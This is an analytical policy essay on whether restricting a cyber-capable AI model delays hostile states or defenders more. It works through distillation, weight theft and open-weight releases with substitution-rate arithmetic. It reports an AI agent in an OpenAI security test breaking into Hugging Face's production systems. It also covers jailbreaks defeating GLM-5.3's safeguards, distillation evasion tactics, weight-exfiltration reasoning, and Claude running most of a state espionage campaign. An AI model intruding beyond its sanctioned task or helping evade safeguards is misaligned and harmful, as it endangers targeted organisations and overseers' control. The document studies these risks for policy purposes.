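Distillation lets a developer partly make up for a shortage of chips and data. The developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is especially useful because it shows how to reach the result. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but US developers' terms of service prohibit competitors from distilling their models without permission.

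Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so many may have looked like ordinary heavy users.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They describe companies that buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", spread their requests over several providers, and switch automatically to another when one blocks them. The US agencies think the Chinese government probably knows about this.

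The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is hard to assess because the agencies do not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Some of their details also look wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because the companies it accuses sell cheaper alternatives to its products.

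Even so, the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 bears directly on restriction. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, a US model helped improve a foreign substitute within weeks of becoming available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is consistent with this. Of the cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026, the only one involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was distillation.

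A developer can fight distillation without withdrawing its model. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less of it.

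If that holds up, the reduction is large, but its effect on the substitution rate is probably smaller. Anthropic calls its evidence early and can count only the distillation it detects. Distillers also keep the data they have already collected. The agencies' list includes models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, so one company's defences may mainly change which model distillers copy.

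Restricting a hosted model to named organisations, as was done with Claude Mythos Preview, goes further because it leaves distillers very few ways to access the model. Suppose that this lowers the invented state's development rate from 0.4 to 0.3 and the rate of foreign release from 0.8 to 0.6, because developers at home and abroad can no longer copy the model. The combined rate falls from 1.3 to 1.0, and the average wait rises from 9 months to 12. The true effect could be much smaller if other models are nearly as good to learn from. Even so, the US developer may have some control over foreign models, since they may be made partly by copying the model it restricts.

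Distillation can also copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits might reflect the safeguards of the US models it learned from. Z.ai, however, seems to have aimed at those skills directly. Anthropic reports that the company, also known as Zhipu, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Restricting only the most dangerous uses of a public model may therefore slow the copying of the abilities behind them, as long as the safeguards hold.

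### Stealing the weights

A state that steals the weights gets the whole model at once, without the imperfections of distillation. It can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved, as it could with an open-weight model. It can also train its own models on as many of the stolen model's answers as it likes, and study the weights for ways around the safeguards on the version that other people still use.

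A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model and software to run it efficiently. Unless it also steals the training data and methods, it cannot easily make the next version, and its copy falls behind as the developer improves the original. Open-weight models usually catch up within months, so theft may only give the state the capability sooner than a free equivalent would. That is very useful for an operation planned for next month, but may make no difference to a programme that starts next year.

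The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in less than eight hours. If the developer lets only one megabyte per second leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft takes a month, and the developer has a much better chance of noticing. Such a limit barely affects normal use, because answers are tiny compared with weights. It doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive plugged into the machines, so developers also need to limit who can access the files and how many copies exist.

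Such measures make theft harder, though perhaps not hard enough to stop the best intelligence services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one since. The large cases that became public in 2026 involved distillation instead.

Model weights can also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, somebody posted them online. A developer that gives selected users only hosted access avoids this risk because the users never receive the weights, although a careless or disloyal user could still share a password.

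The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a state that has stolen a model has reason to keep quiet and the developer may not know about the theft. The leading Chinese developers probably did not have Claude's weights when the distillation campaigns took place, since a company that had them would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to question the model. This is weak evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies, which might keep a stolen model to themselves.

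The rate of theft may also rise as AI gets better at breaking into computers. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was running in an OpenAI security test with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model. Hugging Face mostly distributes weights that are already public, so the intrusion was very different from the theft of a restricted model. But an AI system did get into an AI company's production systems, and a state with a similar model could use it to try to steal a developer's weights.

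Withholding a model does not prevent theft and may encourage it, because a state gains more by stealing something it cannot get any other way. Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them, but this is a weak reason to publish, because publication gives the state the same weights sooner and with certainty.

### Downloading a foreign release

Foreign release takes the least effort of the three routes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. From then on, any state with the recommended 64 chips could run it without asking Moonshot or telling anyone. If Moonshot deleted the files from its site, or the Chinese government ordered it to, copies elsewhere would still work.

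A state without that many chips may be able to use a smaller model. Commey points out that DeepSeek released six smaller versions of its R1 model alongside the original in January 2025. They were less capable but needed much less hardware. In terms of the invented example, each such release raises the foreign-release rate for a different group of states.

Chinese policy matters more to this route than anything the US does. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a commitment to open weights. Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing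 weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which implies that it did not see them as an unacceptable risk.

China has good reasons to let the releases continue. Webster argues that they bring prestige, win foreign users for Chinese technology, and help young companies attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips and would struggle to serve all their users themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the releases as a repeat of Huawei's approach in telecommunications, with companies giving away the weights, selling services around them, and profiting from customers' dependence.

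Webster doubts that the Chinese government would change its mind out of fear of dissidents with open models, because they would still have to communicate over platforms that it monitors closely. AI hacking that threatens Chinese interests is a more plausible reason, since anyone can turn a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese companies, and the danger grows as the models improve.

In October 2026 China proposed curbs on AI exports, and in the same month CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discussed the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. The effect of such curbs on the supply of substitutes would depend on whether they treat publishing weights as an export. A rule about selling hosted services or complete systems to foreign customers might not cover open-weight releases.

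If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, it would still have the models itself, so its own wait for a substitute would hardly change. States that rely on downloading Chinese models would lose their fastest route to a substitute unless China gave them private access, which it could grant to its friends and refuse to others. China could not take back the models they had already downloaded, and they could keep improving those models with their own training. Commey makes a similar point about China's existing rules for public AI services, which impose duties on providers at home but give the government no power over copies abroad.

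American companies also publish weights, which count as foreign releases for a hostile state. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and Commey observes that such support can help defenders at home while hastening substitution abroad. The best American open-weight model is further behind than the best Chinese one, so if Chinese releases ended and American ones continued, the invented state's rate of foreign release might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Its average wait would then rise from 9 months to 13, well short of the two years it would face with no foreign releases.

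### What the US can do about Chinese open weights

US proposals for dealing with Chinese open-weight models mostly concern their use in America. The most drastic is a ban. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) examines what form a ban would take and whether anybody could implement it. Officials could fairly easily forbid government contractors and large cloud companies from running a Chinese model, but finding everyone who had a copy on their own machine would be much harder.

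MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that the US should handle the risk from Chinese models as it would the risk from any model, through mandatory safety testing. Such testing might catch a model that writes insecure code or has hidden faults.

Neither measure would stop a hostile state, which could download the same weights outside the US and use them without a safety certificate. A ban could even widen the gap between that state and American defenders, who would lose access to the model. A ban has its best chance of slowing substitution if Chinese developers publish weights partly to win foreign customers, because losing the American market would then give them less reason to continue. But they could still sell to the rest of the world, and a US ban might make some countries more receptive to them.

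The US can affect the supply of substitutes only before the weights are released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a large model. Others are remote computing and access to the hosted US models that foreign developers distil. Even after a release, chip controls can limit how many copies a hostile state can run, though they will hardly affect a state that wants only a few.

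The US could also try to reach an agreement with China. China can stop a Chinese release directly, with little enforcement effort, and has its own reason to do so if it fears attacks on its networks. But the US would have to offer something in return, perhaps limits on its own open-weight releases or easier access to chips. Easier access to chips would speed up Chinese development, so a deal that delayed a substitute for Russia or Iran could help China develop one sooner.

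The table shows how each policy would likely affect the three routes. The last row covers the restriction of a single US model.

| Policy | Development | Theft | Foreign release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and remote computing | Slow the training of new models | Do not prevent theft, but limit how many copies a thief can run | May delay future releases; cannot affect published weights, but limit how many copies a state can run |
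| Defences against distillation | Slow developers that copy US models | No effect | May delay or weaken future releases that draw on US models |
| Better security for weights | Little effect | Lowers the rate | Little effect |
| Chinese curbs on publishing weights | Little effect on China's own models | No effect | Lower the rate for other states, but leave American releases and existing copies |
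| US ban on using Chinese weights | Little effect | No effect | Little effect, unless losing US customers discourages developers from publishing |
| Restricting a single US model | Makes that model harder to distil; otherwise little effect | Leaves theft possible and may make it more attractive | No effect on published models; may delay those that would have learned from the restricted one |

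## Whom a restriction delays

A restriction often shuts out a hostile state and most defenders at the same time. When a developer withholds a flaw-finding model, an intelligence service and an excluded hospital may both have nothing as good, so both look for a substitute. The service can train a model, steal one or wait for a foreign release. The hospital can wait for the same release or subscribe to a rival company's model. Commey compares how long the two groups go without the capability, giving each a single substitution rate that is the sum of the rates for all its routes. The comparison leaves out defenders to whom the developer gives access from the start.

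### Discounting

Over an unlimited future, both groups would have the capability for infinitely many years, so counting years cannot distinguish them. Commey therefore gives a year less weight the further off it is, which economists call discounting. The discount rate ρ sets how fast the weight falls, so a moment t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as the present.

Commey's illustration uses a discount rate ρ of 0.35 per year, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today, access in two years 50%, and access in five years 17%. Over all future time, these weights add up to 1/ρ, or 2.86. A group that has the model from today onwards has 2.86 discounted years of access, the most any group can have.

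Governments usually discount the future value of roads and dams at a few per cent a year. A much higher rate is easier to defend for an AI model, because people replace the software it can attack and a capability that is rare now may be common in three years.

### Discounted access under restriction

A group that waits exactly T years for a substitute has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. With a constant substitution rate λ the wait is random, and the chance that it ends in a short interval dt around time t is λe^(−λt) dt. Averaging the weight e^(−ρT) over every possible wait gives

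∫ λe^(−λt) · e^(−ρt) dt = λ/(λ + ρ), with t running from zero to infinity.

Dividing by ρ gives the group's discounted access under restriction, λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ at any discount rate, so the state has more discounted access than the defenders exactly when it finds substitutes faster. The discount rate affects only the size of the advantage.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for the state and 0.70 for the defenders.

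| | State | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access if the developer releases | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Discounted access if the developer restricts | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted access lost to restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The state's advantage under restriction is 0.18 discounted years, equivalent to a little over two months of access starting today. With a discount rate near zero, the advantage would approach the difference between the average waits, which is four and a half months. These figures are averages. If the two searches are independent, the defenders find a substitute before the state does 42% of the time.

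Under restriction, the state also loses 0.77 discounted years, more than a quarter of what release would have given it. A government that cares only about slowing the state could call that a success, but defenders lose 0.95 discounted years.

It isn't obvious that a state would obtain a substitute for a restricted model sooner than defenders would. Commey suggests it might, because adversaries may have stronger incentives or better ways around controls. A foreign open-weight release does little to support this view, because a hospital can download the same file. To be faster overall, the state must have routes that defenders lack, such as theft, or be better able to run what it downloads.

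Defenders can also pay for a commercial service under their own name. A hostile state can sign up too, but it has to hide who it is and may lose the account. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, dated when AI systems first found flaws in real software without human help, counting a system only if most of its reports proved valid. The first system that anyone could sign up for came about 5 months after the first system of any kind, and the first open-weight system came about 10 months after it.

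The wait can be even shorter when rival developers have models of similar capability. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute published results for a second developer's model on 30 April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The second model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Any defender who could buy access to the second model had a substitute within weeks.

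### What release adds by a given date

Commey's second result concerns a single date, which is more useful to an official preparing for an election next November than a sum over all future time. By time t, a restricted group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to one, an increase of e^(−λt). Multiplying this increase by q, the model's usefulness to that group, gives q·e^(−λt), the expected capability that release adds.

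With Commey's rates and q equal to 1 for both groups, the amounts are as follows.

| Time since the decision | Added to the state | Added to the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Release adds more to the slower group at every date, and the difference peaks at about 15 months. The difference is small in the first few weeks, when hardly anyone in either group has a substitute, and again after many years, when nearly everyone has one.

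The model may not be equally useful to both groups. If q is its usefulness, and S and D stand for the state and the defenders, release adds more to the defenders only when q_D/q_S is greater than e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t). In a separate part of the paper, Commey sets usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to the state until about seven months, and more to the defenders after that. The difference is slight at six months. At one year, release adds 0.43 for the state and 0.47 for the defenders.

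### Two cases in which release adds more to the adversary

In Commey's first counterexample, defenders find substitutes faster than the adversary does. The adversary finds them at a rate of 0.2 per year, an average wait of five years, and the defenders at 1.5 per year, an average wait of eight months. The model is equally useful to both. After one year, release adds e^(−0.2), or 0.82, for the adversary and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, for the defenders. The adversary gains 3.7 times as much because most of the defenders would have found a substitute by then.

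A rate of 0.2 is hard to believe for any state with plenty of chips while Chinese developers keep publishing strong models. It might be plausible for a state with no AI industry if those releases stopped. The defenders' eight months is more typical. Among systems whose findings held up as often as an expert's, Lbath and colleagues found that the first one open to public sign-up came about nine months after the first overall.

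In Commey's other counterexample, the adversary still obtains substitutes faster than the defenders, at a rate of 2 a year against 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defense. After one year, release adds 5e^(−2), or 0.68, for the adversary and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, for the defenders. The adversary would have had a substitute by then with 86% probability, but the remaining 14% is multiplied by five.

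That margin is small. If the capability were only four times as useful for attack, release would add 0.54 to the adversary's capability, less than the defenders gain. Even with a factor of five, the adversary gains more than the defenders only for the first 13 months. Its total gain is still larger. Discounted at 0.35 and summed over all dates, the added capability is q/(λ + ρ), or 2.13 for the adversary and 1.18 for the defenders. Most of the adversary's gain comes in the early months, before it would have found a substitute.

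Restricting a model's ability to write exploits might delay attackers more than defenders, since an attacker uses the exploit directly and a defender mostly needs it to prove that a flaw is real. Restricting its ability to repair flaws would delay defenders more.

### Access and damage

These results cover who gains access, which is not enough to decide which policy is better. Suppose that a unit of capability lets the state do three units of damage and lets defenders prevent two. With Commey's rates and equal usefulness, release after one year adds 1.16 units of damage and prevents 0.99, so it does net harm even though defenders gain more access than the state. This happens whenever a unit of capability is worth more than 1.28 times as much in attack as in defence. Ranking the policies also requires counting opportunists, who rarely find substitutes and so gain almost the full q from release.

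*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game between a defender and an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. In this model, protection comes from a capability gap, which the developer creates by controlling when each side gets the new generation of models. Immediate release to everybody creates no such gap, but restriction doesn't create one for excluded defenders either. On Commey's figures, after a year of restriction the state has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance, so parity would be an improvement for the defenders. It would be an improvement for society only if it is safer for both sides to have the capability than for perhaps neither to have it.

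### Regular releases and constant rates

Open-weight releases look more regular than Commey's constant rates imply. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports the UK institute's view that the best open-weight models have consistently been about four to seven months behind. Under a constant rate, a release is equally likely at any time, so if waits averaged five and a half months, only a fifth would last four to seven months and half would be shorter.

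AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the latest case, in which a model whose weights came out in November roughly matched a restricted model from June. That five-month gap falls within the four-to-seven-month range. Part of the range comes from differences between tests, so the timing of releases may be more regular than the range suggests.

Suppose a state is certain to have a substitute after 5 months, and a hospital is certain to have one after 12. Releasing the model adds its full capability to both for the first five months, only to the hospital for the next seven, and to neither after that. An official whose deadline falls in month four would therefore have a much stronger case for restriction than one whose deadline falls in month six. Assuming that substitutes arrive at a constant rate hides this difference.

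If the waits were fixed at Commey's averages, the state would have 1.98 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.73, and the state's advantage would grow from 0.18 to 0.24.

The rate may also change from one generation of models to the next. The UK institute found that the lag in cyber ability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A rate estimated on last year's models could therefore be too high or too low.

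### One release for both sides

Commey also assumes that the two groups search independently, which is false when both are waiting for the same foreign developer. GLM-5.3 is an example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do and can also help defenders secure their systems.

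If both groups can get the capability from the same foreign release, Commey's formulas still hold, since each uses only one group's rate. But for the same total rates, a shared release lowers the chance that the state has the capability while the defenders lack it. With independent searches at Commey's rates, 0.95 for the state and 0.70 for the defenders, that chance is 30% after a year. If the shared release contributes 0.6 to each rate, leaving 0.35 and 0.10 from other routes, the chance falls to 15%. If damage is worst when only the state has the model, treating the searches as independent exaggerates the danger of restriction.

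The same release may still reach some people later than others. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held the weights back for two weeks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wanted smaller security teams and open-source developers to have such tools. These users are also the most likely to lack the chips to run a large model, so the state may be running it well before they are.

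### Partial substitutes

Commey's formulas leave out partial substitutes. Suppose the state can also find a weaker model, 60% as useful, at a rate of 2 per year. After a year there is still a 39% chance that it has no full substitute, but in most of those cases it has the weaker model, so release adds only the remaining 40%. The expected addition falls from 0.39 to 0.19 of the full model's usefulness. Leaving out partial substitutes therefore overstates what release gives the state, and may also overstate what it gives defenders.

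Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model got through the institute's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. A state with Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have a substitute for Mythos 5 but still be waiting for one that matches the newer models.

The support built around a model can matter as much as the model's release date. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a system that found nine of nine targets with expert-built support and none when the model worked autonomously. Building that support took specialist knowledge and months of design work. An intelligence service can supply both and start before the substitute arrives, but a volunteer maintainer probably can't.

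### Defenders are not one actor

Using a single rate of 0.70 treats a large bank and an unpaid programmer alike. Suppose instead that half of defenders have a rate of 1.30 and the other half 0.10. The average rate is still 0.70, but under restriction the fast half has 2.25 discounted years of access and the slow half 0.63. The average is 1.44, compared with 1.90 under the single rate. After one year, release adds 0.27 to the fast half and 0.90 to the slow half, an average of 0.59, compared with 0.50 under the single rate.

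Using the average rate always understates how much a restriction harms defenders when their rates differ, because raising a slow group's rate adds more discounted access than lowering a fast group's rate by the same amount removes. The average also hides which defenders are harmed.

Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 94% of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep, whose reports are curated, but only 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly to outside projects. The programmes covered different software and different kinds of flaw, so the gap is not a clean measure of how defenders differ, but it makes it hard to believe that a single defender could represent them all.

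### What would measure the rates

Nobody has yet estimated either rate, as Commey acknowledges. Researchers have measured lags between models, but turning these into rates would mean assuming that each lag is an average wait.

| Measured lag of open-weight systems | Length | Rate per year if it were an average wait |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 3.0–1.7 |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve security benchmarks | 8 months | 1.5 |
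| Lbath and colleagues, flaws in real software, most reports correct | 10 months | 1.2 |
| Lbath and colleagues, flaws in real software, expert accuracy | 14 months | 0.9 |

Commey assumes 0.95 for adversaries, which is at the slow end. Lbath and colleagues call their real-software figures upper bounds on the lag, because someone may have used a system successfully before anybody documented it. But all these lags leave out the time needed to put a model to use. They are also the same for both groups, so we can't tell from them which group is faster.

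Researchers can estimate the rate at which defenders obtain substitutes. Commey suggests recording when each model's developer announced it, when people could use it as a hosted service, when its weights came out, and when each kind of user had it working. Researchers could then follow a sample of hospitals and divide the number that obtained a substitute by the total time they all spent waiting.

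Suppose researchers follow 50 hospitals for a year. Twenty obtain a substitute after an average of six months, and thirty are still waiting at the end. The total wait is 10 hospital-years for the twenty and 30 for the rest, so the rate of obtaining a substitute is 20/40, or 0.5 per year. Counting only the twenty successes would give a rate of 2, which is four times too high. Published accounts of defenders using AI have this bias because hospitals that never got a model have little to report.

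The effect of a restriction on states is much harder to study because there are only a few of them, they differ greatly, and they hide their successes. Researchers could look for a change in attacks, but Lbath and colleagues found none in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Among flaws listed within 90 days of disclosure, the median time to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. States may not have adequate substitutes, or they may be using them in ways the catalogue misses.

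Officials therefore have to choose the state's rate by judgement. Release adds 0.41 to the state after a year if the rate is 0.9, but only 0.05 if it is 3.0.

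## When the adversary already has a substitute

The faster a state finds substitutes, the less it gains from the release of a restricted model. If it already has a substitute, it may gain nothing, and restricting the model then seems to hurt only other people.

1. The state has an adequate substitute for the restricted model.
2. Restricting the model therefore leaves the state's capability unchanged.
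3. The restriction takes something useful from defenders.
4. So the restriction does more harm than good unless it prevents enough harm of other kinds, such as attacks by opportunists.

The conclusion follows if all the premises above are true, but any of them can be false. The state may not have the substitute that officials think it has. Even an adequate substitute may be slightly worse than the restricted model, so the state could still gain something from access to it. Defenders may lose very little from the restriction if they can use the same substitute.

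### Weighing release against control

Commey compares two policies for a model whose equivalent the state already has. The developer either publishes the weights with safeguards or keeps control of the model. Publishing gives higher welfare when

(Δb + Δh − Δm)/ρ > ΔI.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δb | Extra benefits per year from release, apart from security, such as research, competition and privacy | 0.10 |
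| Δh | Harm per year that defenders prevent because release gives them a usable model | 0.30 |
| Δm | Extra harm per year from opportunists who use the released model | 0.20 |
| ρ | Discount rate per year | 0.35 |
| ΔI | Extra one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights | 0.38 |

The values of ρ and ΔI are Commey's illustrative ones, and the other three are invented.

The formula has no term for the state's attacks because they do the same damage under both policies, and that damage cancels out when we subtract one policy's welfare from the other's. The result is therefore the same whether the state does 5 units of damage a year or 500.

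In the example, release brings a net benefit of 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.20 a year. Dividing this constant yearly benefit by ρ gives a discounted total of 0.57. Subtracting the one-time loss of 0.38 leaves 0.19, so release is better.

If opportunists would do 0.30 of extra harm a year instead of 0.20, the net benefit falls to 0.10 a year, which is worth 0.29 in total, and control is better by 0.09, even though nothing about the state has changed. Two officials can therefore agree that the state already has the capability and still disagree about release, because they expect different amounts of harm from opportunists.

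Multiplying ΔI by ρ gives the yearly net benefit that release needs to break even, which is 0.133 here. Commey's illustrative values are 0.26 a year for the extra benefits of safeguarded release and 0.21 for the extra opportunistic harm. Safeguarded release is then better if it lets defenders prevent more than 0.08 of harm a year. Without safeguards, defenders would have to prevent 0.46, mainly because more opportunists would misuse the model. Safeguards can therefore determine whether release is worthwhile even if the state can easily remove them.

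Δh is the benefit defenders get from release beyond what they get from control. A developer that gives more defenders access to a controlled model therefore lowers Δh and weakens the case for publishing the weights.

### What the state gains from a better model

The restricted model may still be faster, more reliable or cheaper to run than the state's substitute, or able to handle more targets at once. Commey's formula leaves out these advantages by assuming that the state's capability is the same under both policies.

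The formula can be extended with one more term. Let Δs be the extra harm per year that the state does under release because the restricted model is better than its substitute. Release is then better when

(Δb + Δh − Δm − Δs)/ρ > ΔI.

A small Δs reverses the result of the first example. With Δs at 0.07, the net benefit falls from 0.20 to 0.13 a year. That is worth 0.37 in total, just under the one-time loss of 0.38, so control is better by about 0.01. If the state already does 0.70 of harm a year with its substitute, a model that made its attacks 10% more damaging would add 0.07.

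How much a better model would help depends on what limits the state. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed about half as many attack-development tasks as Mythos 5, but a state with enough chips could run two copies of GLM-5.3. An agency that already steals more documents than its analysts can read gains little from stealing them faster. Low reliability is harder to make up for, because one failed attempt can alert the target.

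The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts forever. If the state gets an equally good substitute after six months, a Δs of 0.07 adds only 0.03 to the total harm, and release remains better by 0.16. For restriction to be better, the extra harm the model lets the state do would have to reach a rate of 0.42 a year during those six months. A developer decides about one model at a time, and rivals soon catch up with each one, so the calculation should usually treat the advantage as temporary.

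### States that used Claude anyway

If substitutes were as good as the best US models, states that had them would have little reason to use the US models, especially hosted ones. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

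The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

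Anthropic describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Chinese developers had already published capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. Yet the group used a US service whose provider could watch its activity and banned its accounts over the ten days after the discovery. The group presumably expected a benefit that outweighed this risk, most likely the speed and volume of the work.

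Anthropic doesn't say why the group chose Claude. It can see only how its own models are used, so the group may have used Chinese models as well. Chinese models may have been too weak for long operations in September 2025. If so, the group had no adequate substitute for this task, and we can infer little from its choice about a state that has one.

Anthropic's later cases come from a period when the gap was smaller, with open-weight models only months behind throughout. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted a suspected Russian state-linked group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stopped Chinese-speaking operators who had targeted about 50 organisations and collected material matching the priorities of state intelligence.

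The report measures what attackers gained from AI by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. None of the attacks depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. AI let the attackers do much more work with fewer people, which is the kind of gain Δs represents.

Some reasons for using Claude have nothing to do with its quality. Anthropic notes that criminals who steal a customer's access get computing power at someone else's expense and hide behind the customer's name. For them, a US model can be cheaper than an open-weight model they have to run themselves. But one Russian-speaking criminal who already had access to public Claude models tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased one, without success. At least one capable attacker, then, did not think the public models were good enough.

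All the cyber operations in the report used Claude models that were already public and less capable than Fable or Mythos. These operations are evidence that attackers with alternatives may still value a US model, but they don't show how much more a state would have done with a restricted one.

Using a hosted model also exposed the attackers to Anthropic, which could ban their accounts, study their operations and notify the organisations they had targeted. When a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the group has that chance. If a state would otherwise use a secret substitute, offering it a slightly better but closely monitored service could reduce the damage the state does. Publishing the model's weights would remove this advantage.

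### Secret and public substitutes

How much defenders lose from a restriction depends on how the state got its substitute. A state that has stolen a model or built one in a government laboratory can keep it to itself, but if the state downloaded a foreign open-weight model, others can download it too, including hospitals and criminals.

GLM-5.3 has served as a public substitute of this kind. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 1,000 flaws rated critical or high. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, so volunteers without expensive chips can benefit. The same week, researchers at the company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 allow help with developing exploits, which is useful to attackers as well as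 to people testing their own systems.

A public substitute therefore reduces both what defenders gain from release and the extra harm that release lets opportunists do. It may also reduce the harm from irreversibility, since an equivalent model is already public and can't be recalled. The table compares the first example, now assuming the substitute is secret, with an invented case in which it is public.

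| | Secret substitute | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Other benefits of release (Δb) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Harm that defenders prevent (Δh) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Extra harm by opportunists (Δm) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit per year | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| One-time loss (ΔI) | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Advantage of release | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With a public substitute, release is still better, but the choice matters much less. If the substitute were as good as the restricted model and as easy for everyone to use, every term would be zero, and the restriction would neither harm defenders nor protect anyone. In practice, a public substitute helps a bank with its own servers more than a hospital without them, so some defenders would still lose from the restriction.

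The result depends on how far the one-time loss falls when a public substitute exists. If the loss stayed at 0.38, control would be better by 0.24. An official who cited a foreign open-weight model to dismiss the danger of release, but forgot that defenders can download it too, would overstate the case for release.

Commey's formula also treats the defenders' gain from release as permanent, an assumption that fits a secret substitute better than a public one. If defenders find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.70 per year, the discounted value of their gain in the first example falls from 0.86 to 0.29. With the other terms unchanged, control is then better than release by 0.38. The formula is therefore least reliable when defenders can expect a substitute soon.

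A secret substitute is also bad for defenders because, in Commey's fuller model, harm depends on the gap between the state's capability and theirs, and rises faster as the gap widens. Defenders who lack the model therefore need it most when the state already has an equivalent. With Commey's illustrative values, giving them the model reduces yearly harm by 0.88 if the state has a substitute, but only by 0.38 if it has none.

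### How sure officials need to be

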